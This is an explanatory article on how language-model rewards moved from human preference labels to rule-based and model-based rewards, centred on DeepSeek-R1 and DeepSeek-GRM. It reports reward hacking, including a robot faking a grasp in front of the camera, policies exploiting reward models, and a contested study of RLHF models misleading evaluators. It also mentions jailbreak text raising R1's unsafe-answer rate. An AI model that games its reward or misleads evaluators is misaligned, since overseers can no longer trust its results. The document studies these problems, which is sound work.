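# DeepSeek-R1 and the move from human preference labels to rule-based and model-based rewards

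## How were language models rewarded before DeepSeek-R1?

A large language model first learns by predicting the next word across a vast body of text. It can then continue almost any document, but that is different from answering a question well or refusing a harmful request. Developers therefore train it further, in a stage called post-training. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, some procedure scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For several years the scores came mainly from people's choices between answers. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, got most of its scores from fixed rules instead.

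The model being trained is called the policy model, or policy. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y, and the score r(x, y) is the reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many methods treat prompts as independent and look for the policy with the highest average reward. In supervised fine-tuning, the model instead imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning, researchers only tell the model how well it did, as the researcher Emma Jordan puts it in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. The model therefore has only the reward to learn from, and any mistakes in the reward affect what it learns.

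### Fitting a reward to people's choices

Some behaviours are easy to recognise but hard to specify in a reward formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained game-playing agents and simulated robots on people's choices instead. Non-experts watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one, and they needed to see less than 1% of what the agent did. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which one person made in less than an hour. A reward formula that the researchers spent two hours writing produced a less elegant flip.

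*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that became standard for language models. The researchers started from OpenAI's GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Then the contractors ranked sets of four to nine model answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, so this was a quick way to collect comparisons. A second language model, altered to output a single number, learned to predict which answer in each pair the contractors had preferred. This second model is called the reward model. Finally, the policy answered about 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and the Proximal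 Policy Optimization (PPO) algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher scores.

The link between a choice and a number is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Scores of 2 for A and 1 for B give σ(1), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that a person picks A about 73% of the time. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r_w − r_l), where w marks the winner and l the loser. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so 102 and 101 would also give 73%, and this percentage doesn't measure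 whether either answer is good.

During the last stage, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty, β log[π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)], from the reward because a policy that drifts too far from the fine-tuned model it started as begins to exploit the reward model. The average of the log term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, so the penalty grows on average as the policy moves away from the fine-tuned model.

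The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and that they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. To save money, the researchers had only one contractor label most comparisons, so the data mostly don't show where people disagreed. The reward model also reflected a fair amount of the researchers' own judgement, since they wrote the labelling instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. They had contractors put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

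### What was wrong with preference labels

Human preference labels become expensive because a project needs tens of thousands of them, and may need new ones whenever the developer changes the objective. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that comparing two summaries costs $0.67 when a human does it and $0.06 when a language model does, excluding the cost of training annotators or hiring experts.

Labels are also limited by what the annotator can see. In the 2017 experiments, a robot supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The researchers fixed that case by adding lines to the picture so that people could judge depth.

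The evidence is shakier for language models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three to ten minutes to judge answers from before and after RLHF. Evaluators accepted wrong answers more often after RLHF, by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long passage and 18 on programming, while the answers were hardly more correct. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, then examined the study's code. In the passage test, the reward model had never seen the passage, and the policy saw a version cut so short that some 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, which left little besides persuasion to reward. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll corrected these faults in one of the passage set-ups, they found no support for the original claim.

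They did not rerun the programming experiment. There, a program earned the training reward by passing the two simplest of the benchmark's automatic tests, not by scoring well with a model of human preferences. Wen and colleagues had chosen those two tests to mimic how hurried evaluators check code. The result is at least as much evidence against rewards based on limited tests as against human labels.

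The other complaint concerns the reward model itself. It is an imperfect copy of the annotators, and a policy trained against it for long enough finds the imperfections. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model, the "gold" model, play the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, smaller proxy reward models learned from those labels, and a policy trained against a proxy while the gold model kept an independent score. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell as the policy kept chasing the proxy. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

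$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. Differentiating gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). More comparisons raised gold scores and lessened the decline, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. In these runs, the KL penalty acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold score reachable at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

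The curve shows one model's errors as measured by another, the gold model, and does not directly measure people's disapproval. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall also appears in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It defines over-optimisation as the falling part of the curve, where more proxy reward means less true reward.

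### Letting a model compare

A language model can supply the labels if collecting them from people is too expensive. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, did this for harmlessness in *Constitutional AI*. They began with an assistant that had been trained with ordinary RLHF only to be helpful. It complied, for example, when asked for help hacking a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then prompted it to identify what was harmful in its answer and to rewrite it, and they fine-tuned a model on such rewrites.

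The second phase follows RLHF, except that a feedback model replaces people in comparing answers for harmlessness. The fine-tuned model generates two answers to a prompt. The feedback model is given both, along with one of 16 written principles drawn at random, and answers a multiple-choice question about which is better. Under one principle, the better answer is the one that sounds more like "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person". The probabilities the feedback model assigns to "A" and "B" become the label. This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, which were combined with 135,296 human helpfulness comparisons to train a reward model. The general method became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

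Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for harm. Part of that gap may come from a change in the workers' instructions between labeling the training data and comparing the assistants. The older labels had rewarded evasive replies because workers picked whichever answer was more harmless. For the comparison, the researchers told workers to prefer an answer that engaged with the question when both were equally harmless.

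Bai and colleagues describe their principles as fairly ad hoc and say that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them. The principles mattered a good deal in practice. Over-trained models became harsh, or added reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts, and the researchers responded in part by rewriting principles to discourage overreaction. People still had to read the output to find such problems, but they could correct them by writing a few sentences, where RLHF would have needed a new batch of labels.

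Model labels may also fail differently from human labels. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) offers the rule of thumb that human data is high in noise and low in bias. Noise from many annotators partly averages out, but a bias in a single feedback model affects every comparison, and more data will not remove it.

### Letting a program check

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the subjective judgements behind RLHF with the checks available in mathematics and code, where a program can test whether the final answer matches a known one or whether the code passes its tests.

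Reinforcement learning on reasoning became prominent in September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of problems with one attempt each, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI did not explain how it computed the rewards, so it is only an inference that they came from automatic checks. The inference fits the uneven gains, since human raters preferred an early version, o1-preview, by a wide margin for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some natural-language tasks.

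Two months later came an open account, and a name. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, described "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR. It keeps the RLHF objective, KL penalty included, and replaces the reward model with a function:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if the answer is correct,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

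Lambert and colleagues used 29,946 prompts. About half were mathematics problems from two public collections, GSM8K and MATH. For these, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the answer key. The rest included instructions that a program can check, such as "your answer should contain exactly 3 paragraphs". They credit earlier work that had already rewarded correct mathematics or working code. Their contribution was to make training on such rewards a stage in building a general-purpose assistant, after supervised fine-tuning and training on preference pairs.

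| Score before → after the RLVR stage | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 → 87.6 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 94.2 → 95.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 42.0 → 43.7 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 59.9 → 67.3 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 85.0 → 86.0 |
| Safety | 87.2 → 85.5 | 89.0 → 88.3 | 85.5 → 86.7 |
| Average of all tests | 64.7 → 65.1 | 76.2 → 76.2 | 79.6 → 80.7 |

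These gains are modest and mostly on the skills that the checks covered. The one large gain is 7.4 points on MATH at 405 billion parameters, and nearly half of it reverses a drop from 63.4 to 59.9 that the preference stage had caused.

Over-optimisation happened even when the reward came from comparing two numbers, a check that flattery cannot influence. When Lambert and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, the policy drifted further from its starting point and its average score across all tests usually fell, presumably because the check covers only the final answer and not the rest of the response. Adding a reward model's scores to the check only made the results noisier. Preference data was still useful elsewhere in training. PPO needs a helper model that estimates how much reward a half-written answer will earn, and training went best when that helper started out as a reward model fitted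 to preference data.

### Human anchors

In each of these methods there is some point at which human judgement fixes what counts as a good answer. That point is a human anchor, and it can sit in four places:

- Preference labels, where a person picks the better of two answers and a reward model generalises from the picks.
- Example answers, which the policy imitates in supervised fine-tuning. They can steer a judge as well: Bai and colleagues showed their feedback model worked examples of the labelling task.
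- Reference answers and tests, where people settle in advance what a program will accept, and also which tasks are worth checking.
- Written principles, which a model applies when it judges. The labelling instructions that Ouyang and colleagues gave their contractors did much the same job for human judges.

Most systems have several anchors, and a mistake does more damage at some than at others. A careless preference label is one among tens of thousands, but a wrong entry in an answer key penalises every correct attempt at that problem throughout training. Constitutional AI used 16 principles to judge 182,831 comparisons, or about 11,400 per principle, so a badly worded principle would have done far more damage than a single annotator's mistake.

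## How did DeepSeek-R1 replace human preference labels, and where did people remain?

DeepSeek trained two reasoning models from the same starting point, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned only to continue text. R1-Zero got all its rewards from rules. R1, the better-known model, also learned from example answers and from reward models. Comparing the two shows how far rules alone could go and what DeepSeek had to add to get a general assistant.

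### R1-Zero: training on rules alone

For R1-Zero, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, skipped the usual fine-tuning on example answers because they suspected that imitating human reasoning would keep the model from finding better ways to reason. Their prompt told the model only to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward had two parts with equal weight:

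$$\text{Reward} = \text{Reward}_{\text{accuracy}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{format}}.$$

For a mathematics problem, a program compared the final answer with a reference answer and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it ran the code on test cases. The model also received a format reward for using the reasoning tags. Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning, so a correct guess received the same reward as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning.

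The helper model that PPO uses to score half-written answers takes up a lot of memory, and its predictions are hard to get right when the policy may reverse its argument thousands of words later. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers had introduced in 2024, does without it. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward r_i with the rest of the group:

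$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}.$$

Here r̄ is the mean of the group's G rewards, s_r is their standard deviation, and A_i is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

R1-Zero generated a group of 16 answers to each question. Suppose all 16 follow the format and 4 are correct. The format reward is the same for every answer, so subtracting the mean removes it. The mean accuracy reward is 4/16 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one answer were correct, it would get +3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

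Unanimous groups are common. Bay and Yearick calculate in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous, based on measured solve rates for the 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, samples extra questions and discards unanimous groups.

The division by the standard deviation is contested. Bay and Yearick prove that, when k of G answers are correct, a question's update scales with √(k(G−k))/G. Without the division, it would scale with the square of that number. The division therefore raises the weight of a question that the model solves once in 16 tries from less than a quarter to about half that of a question it solves 8 times. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this extra weight on very hard and very easy questions a bias.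 They found another in a version of GRPO that also divides each answer's contribution by its length, which makes the penalty per word smaller for a long wrong answer than for a short one. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, and Guo and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may explain part of the growth. When they removed both divisions, wrong answers stopped getting longer and accuracy held up.

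The full GRPO objective also limits how far each update can move the policy:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{ref}).$$

Here ρ_i is the probability of answer i under the updated policy, divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Clipping removes the benefit of pushing this ratio past a set limit. The last term is a KL penalty like the one in RLHF, but DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the policy's drift but did not keep it close to the initial model.

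R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. The average human competitor scored 37.8%. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, so the rules scored about 5.3 million answers, far more than people could have compared. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME and 75% on the 2025 AIME, which came out after its training, so leaked test questions probably don't explain R1-Zero's improvement.

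Guo and colleagues avoided neural reward models on reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training. Retraining the reward models would also have taken computing power and complicated the process. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the team describes trying a reward model that scored each step of an argument. They found it hard to define a step or tell whether one was correct, and concluded that the method led to reward hacking.

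### The four stages of R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese and English within a single chain of thought. The model also did badly on open-ended requests. DeepSeek built R1 in four stages to fix these problems.

R1-Zero generated chains of thought, and filters kept those with correct answers and readable formatting. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same way, and people checked its output. Fine-tuning V3-Base on these few thousand examples produced a checkpoint called Dev1.

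For reinforcement learning on reasoning, DeepSeek used the same kind of rule-based rewards as for R1-Zero and added one for the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, the added reward slightly lowered coding scores, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read. This stage produced the intermediate model Dev2.

DeepSeek made Dev3 by fine-tuning V3-Base, rather than the second-stage model, on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were correct answers that the second-stage model had given to reasoning questions. For some of these questions, DeepSeek-V3, the finished assistant built on V3-Base, compared the answer with the reference. The other 200,000 or so examples covered writing, translation, factual questions and other general tasks, and part of them came from V3's own fine-tuning data.

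The last stage ran reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps on both reasoning questions and general requests. Rules still scored the answers to reasoning questions, while two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, scored the responses to general requests.

### Who taught the reward models?

In ordinary RLHF, people compare answers to train the helpfulness reward model. DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward model instead learned from 66,000 pairs of answers in which DeepSeek-V3 had picked the better one. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order so that any bias towards the first answer would tend to cancel out. DeepSeek averaged the four scores and kept only pairs with a clear difference. It also balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers so that the reward model wouldn't simply learn to prefer long ones. These steps don't remove preferences that V3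 shows consistently.

This method uses AI feedback for helpfulness, as Constitutional AI had for harmlessness. The human input is in the judge's instructions, which told V3 to write its own answer first, correct any mistakes in the two candidates, and then consider whether each was "helpful, relevant, and concise", with creativity and novelty counting "when needed". DeepSeek took the format of these instructions from ArenaHard, a public test of chat assistants.

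The safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under predefined guidelines. Guo and colleagues do not say whether people or a model applied the labels. The safety model scored the whole response, including the chain of thought, while the helpfulness model scored only the final summary that the user would read.

DeepSeek used the two reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. In a run of about 700 steps, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's success rate on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell by up to about eight percentage points. This resembles the over-optimisation curve that Gao and colleagues had measured using a model in place of people. However, DeepSeek's result shows that optimising for the helpfulness score damaged coding ability, not whether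 people would have liked the high-scoring answers less.

### What each stage changed

Guo and colleagues tested the model after every stage. In the table below, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard measure how well a model answers open-ended requests, while the other four tests use fixed checks to score answers.

| | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics, %) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
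| Codeforces (programming, rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, %) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (checkable instructions, %) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Rule-based rewards mostly improved what the rules checked. Between Dev1 and Dev2, the AIME score rose by 15 points, while AlpacaEval rose from 50.1 to 55.8 and ArenaHard fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The final stage mostly improved AlpacaEval, which rose from 62.1 to 87.6, and ArenaHard, which rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while AIME gained less than two points.

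The preference rewards are the most likely cause of that jump, but the final stage also included 1,700 steps of training with rule-based rewards and some new instruction data, and DeepSeek did not report a run without the reward models. The human-edited examples mattered about as much. Dev1, which was trained on a few thousand of them without reinforcement learning, scored 25.4 points higher on AlpacaEval than R1-Zero, and the final stage added another 25.5 points. However, Dev1 scored much lower than R1-Zero on AIME.

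The two open-ended tests have a more serious problem. GPT-4 Turbo judges both, and V3 had used ArenaHard's prompt format to label the reward data. R1 was therefore trained on rewards based on one model's use of ArenaHard's criteria before another model graded it on ArenaHard. Some of the gain may come from learning what model judges score highly. IF-Eval, which a program scores, offers a partial check, and R1's score on it rose by 5.2 points in the final stage.

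Human votes are better evidence that people liked R1's answers. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare two anonymous answers to their own request and pick the one they prefer. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini-Exp-1206 in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. The votes cover only the finished model, so they can't show which training stage led to this result.

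The safety results were weaker. DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions, and GPT-4o judged 25.2% of R1's answers unsafe, compared with 17.6% of V3's. When DeepSeek added text designed to get around the model's safeguards, R1's rate rose to 85.9%. DeepSeek reported no such scores for earlier checkpoints, so the effect of the safety reward is unknown. DeepSeek's online service also uses a separate filter, in which V3 checks suspicious conversations against eleven written safety standards. With the filter, R1's unsafe rate fell to 8.5% on the original questions and 4.3% on those with the added text, but refusals increased greatly.

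### Where people remained

No step of R1's published recipe required a person to choose between two answers. Human judgement still influenced the model through the answer keys, the tests, the example answers and the text V3-Base was trained on.

The rules needed known answers to check R1's responses against. DeepSeek supplied them for 26,000 mathematics questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was too hard to determine. The choice of reward therefore limited the mathematics R1 practised to problems whose answers a program could match.

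Programming problems needed test cases, but the competition sites did not publish theirs. DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generated candidate tests. DeepSeek then filtered these tests using earlier verdicts on real submissions. It discarded any test that a correct submission failed, and from the rest it chose tests that caught incorrect submissions.

People influenced R1's style more directly. The annotators who rewrote its chains of thought preferred a first-person voice, so R1 says "I" more often than R1-Zero. DeepSeek chose this voice to give users a better experience, but Guo and colleagues warn that it may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the vivid reasoning mainly reflects DeepSeek's own design. Annotators also checked the chains of thought that V3 wrote for general requests. The examples reused from V3 carried over whatever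 judgements had gone into that earlier data.

Little is known about these annotators. Ouyang and colleagues described their contractors and how often the contractors agreed with one another. By contrast, Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* (2025) gives DeepSeek zero for disclosing who produced its human data, what instructions they had and how it paid them. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the annotators counted as a good chain of thought.

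Pre-training may be the largest human contribution and is the hardest to measure. V3-Base learned from web pages and e-books that contained much mathematics and code, including worked reasoning. Before any reinforcement learning, it wrote remarks such as "Wait, I'm overthinking" when Liu and colleagues gave it 500 mathematics questions. Such words became five to seven times as frequent during R1-Zero's training, so the rewards seem to have strengthened an existing behavior. Liu and colleagues also found that answers containing such remarks weren't necessarily more accurate.

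Controlled experiments support the idea that reinforcement learning depends on what a model has already learned. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models on artificial arithmetic stories, so that they knew exactly what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning carried a skill over to a new kind of story when that kind made up 1% of the pre-training examples, but not when it made up 0.1% or less. These models were thousands of times smaller than R1, but DeepSeek saw a similar result in its own early attempts, when general models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on the AIME.

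DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in the pre-training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Those models had learned from human preferences, so some of that judgement may have reached R1 indirectly. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. To check whether such examples were necessary, DeepSeek applied its method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model released before OpenAI's o1. The trained model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary assistant version of the same model. The method therefore did not need exposure to o1's reasoning to work, at least on a base model already specialised in mathematics.

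Guo and colleagues write that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that when a model assigns the reward, the policy becomes more likely to find ways to exploit it as training goes on. In the *Nature* supplement, they report that having a model compare an answer with a reference worked well for replies of a phrase or a sentence but carried over poorly to long-form writing, where correctness is more subjective. For such tasks they relied on examples made with human annotation and a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, and they describe going further as an open challenge.

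## Can a model learn to judge answers that no rule can check?

In April 2025, three months after R1's release, DeepSeek researchers published a way to score open-ended answers. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a generative reward model (GRM), which writes a critique and takes its score from that critique. The 27-billion-parameter judge started as Gemma 2, an open model from Google.

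### How the judge reaches a score

An ordinary reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so running it again adds nothing. A model that writes before it scores can write something different on each run, and combining several runs may cancel some of its mistakes. Liu and colleagues wanted a judge that would improve this way with more computing power. They also wanted it to handle any number of answers, which a model that only picks the better of two can't do. DeepSeek-GRM therefore gives each answer its own whole-number score from 1 to 10.

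Liu and colleagues' prompt gives the judge four general criteria: following instructions, usefulness, level of detail and relevance. The judge adds principles that suit the particular question and gives each a weight. It then critiques the answers and writes the overall scores itself, rather than having a program calculate them from the weights. In one published example, a user wanted code for a number sequence. The judge gave 40% of the weight to computing the sequence correctly, 30% to readable code, 20% to handling unusual inputs and 10% to efficiency. The researchers found that badly chosen weights sometimes led to wrong verdicts.

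### A rule that checks preferences

The training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, begins with supervised fine-tuning. An older DeepSeek model, V2.5, judged each set of answers three times. The researchers already had labels for the best answers, so they discarded every judgement that gave a different answer the top score. They also dropped questions that V2.5 judged correctly all three times, because these were too easy. For some questions they ran V2.5 again with the best answer named in the prompt, but it sometimes jumped to the known conclusion in its critiques. They then fine-tuned Gemma on about 186,000 of the remaining judgements, mixed with roughly 1.07 million general instruction examples.

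Reinforcement learning with GRPO followed, on 237,000 examples. The judge wrote four judgements of the same answers, and each received the reward

$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the labelled best answer gets the highest score,} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose three of the four judgements agree with the label. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each of the three gets an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73. Training then makes the fourth judgement less likely, along with the principles and critique that led to it. In some examples, the judge saw only one answer to a question with a checkable solution and had to mark it right or wrong.

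This rule is as mechanical as the one that scored R1's mathematics, but for most open-ended questions it checks whether the judge agrees with preference data, in which a person or a model has already decided which answer was better. If those decisions favour long answers, the judge gets more reward by favouring them too.

As with R1-Zero, the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so a critique that picks the labelled answer for a bad reason still earns +1. Luck matters more here because a guess between two answers is right about half the time, whereas a guess at the answer to a competition problem is almost never right.

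In one published failure, a user had complained that a chatbot's real-time cryptocurrency prices were wrong. In one reply, the chatbot said it had no live data and explained where to find prices. In another, it apologised and listed "updated" prices. DeepSeek-GRM scored the first reply 7 and the second 5, but the second was labelled as better. Liu and colleagues count this as the model's mistake, since it could not check the prices. A reader could reasonably agree with the model, but in training its judgement would have earned −1 for contradicting the label.

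### Who supplied the labels?

The labels came from a mixture of people, models and answer keys:

- HelpSteer2-Preference records the choices of human annotators, including how strongly they preferred the winner.
- UltraFeedback consists of AI feedback. Liu and colleagues relabelled part of it because of quality problems, but they do not say who did the relabelling.
- For MATH, the collection of competition problems, a program compared sampled answers with the answer key and paired right ones with wrong ones.
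- The rest came from two public collections, Skywork-Reward-Preference and OffsetBias, and from DeepSeek's internal data. Liu and colleagues do not say who labelled these.

They also give no breakdown by source, so the human share of the labels is unknown.

The answer-key labels also helped the judge outside mathematics. When Liu and colleagues left out the MATH data, the judge's accuracy on Chat Hard, a set of tricky conversational comparisons, fell from 78.3% to 70.4%, while its accuracy on easier chat rose slightly, from 94.1% to 96.1%. Training a judge to tell right solutions from wrong ones seems to help it rely less on an answer's surface features.

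### What makes a principle good?

Before training the judge, Liu and colleagues tested whether principles help. For each test question, they had GPT-4o write principles and score the answers four times, and they kept the principles that had led it to favour the answer labelled as better. They then compared judging with no principles, with a model's own principles and with the filtered ones. They ran the comparison on Chat Hard and on pairs of answers based on IFEval, where the better answer is the one that follows a checkable instruction.

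| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4o, Chat Hard | Gemma, Chat Hard | GPT-4o, IFEval | Gemma, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No principles | 76.1 | 59.1 | 56.0 | 56.1 |
| The model's own principles | 75.9 | 64.0 | 55.6 | 55.8 |
| Filtered principles | 77.8 | 68.0 | 57.5 | 57.3 |

Writing down principles helped only Gemma, and only on Chat Hard. Filtering them against the labels helped in all four cases, so the quality seems to come mostly from the selection. However, the filter used the labels of the test questions themselves, so the gains in the last row come partly from information about the right answers that the filtered principles carried.

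A later experiment avoids this problem by having GPT-4o judge the same questions using principles that the trained DeepSeek-GRM wrote without seeing the labels. GPT-4o scored 78.1% on Chat Hard and 58.3% on IFEval, slightly better than with the filtered principles. DeepSeek-GRM had apparently learned from label-based selection during training how to write useful principles for new questions. Still, GPT-4o scored only about two points higher on each test than it did without principles.

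### Voting

DeepSeek-GRM can use more computing power by judging the same answers several times, with the answers in random order, and adding up the scores. Suppose three judgements of answers A and B give (7, 6), (5, 8) and (9, 6). The totals are 21 for A and 20 for B, so A barely wins. Adding scores separates answers more finely than a single score from 1 to 10 can.

Some judgements are bad, so Liu and colleagues trained a second model, the meta reward model, to filter them. It reads the question, the answers and the judgement, and estimates how likely the judgement is to be correct. Normally, only the half of the judgements with the highest estimates count in the vote. If the meta reward model drops the (5, 8) judgement in the example, the totals become 16 and 12, and A wins clearly.

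In the number-sequence example, the three judgements' real scores for the two programs were (8, 8), (5, 9) and (7, 10), for totals of 20 and 27. The label also favoured the second program. The meta reward model scored the tied judgement −15.8 and the other two 1.3 and 1.7. It learned what counts as a correct judgement from the same kind of preference labels as the judge, so it can remove careless judgements but has no independent way to detect errors in the labels.

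### How well did it work?

Liu and colleagues measured how often the judge picked the answer labelled best on four sets of comparisons. Reward Bench covers chat, safety and reasoning. PPE Preference contains choices by members of the public, and PPE Correctness contains pairs in which one answer is verifiably right. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness. For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary scalar reward model, which outputs only a number, from the same base model on the same preference data.

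| Accuracy (%) | Reward Bench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one pass | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes and meta reward model | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |

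With the meta reward model, a fairly small judge overtook GPT-4o, then among the strongest general models. Voting alone was not enough. The single pass in the table always picks the most probable next word, while voting needs some randomness, and one judgement sampled this way scores only 67.9. Thirty-two votes therefore gain 3.1 points over one sampled judgement but only 1.1 over the single pass.

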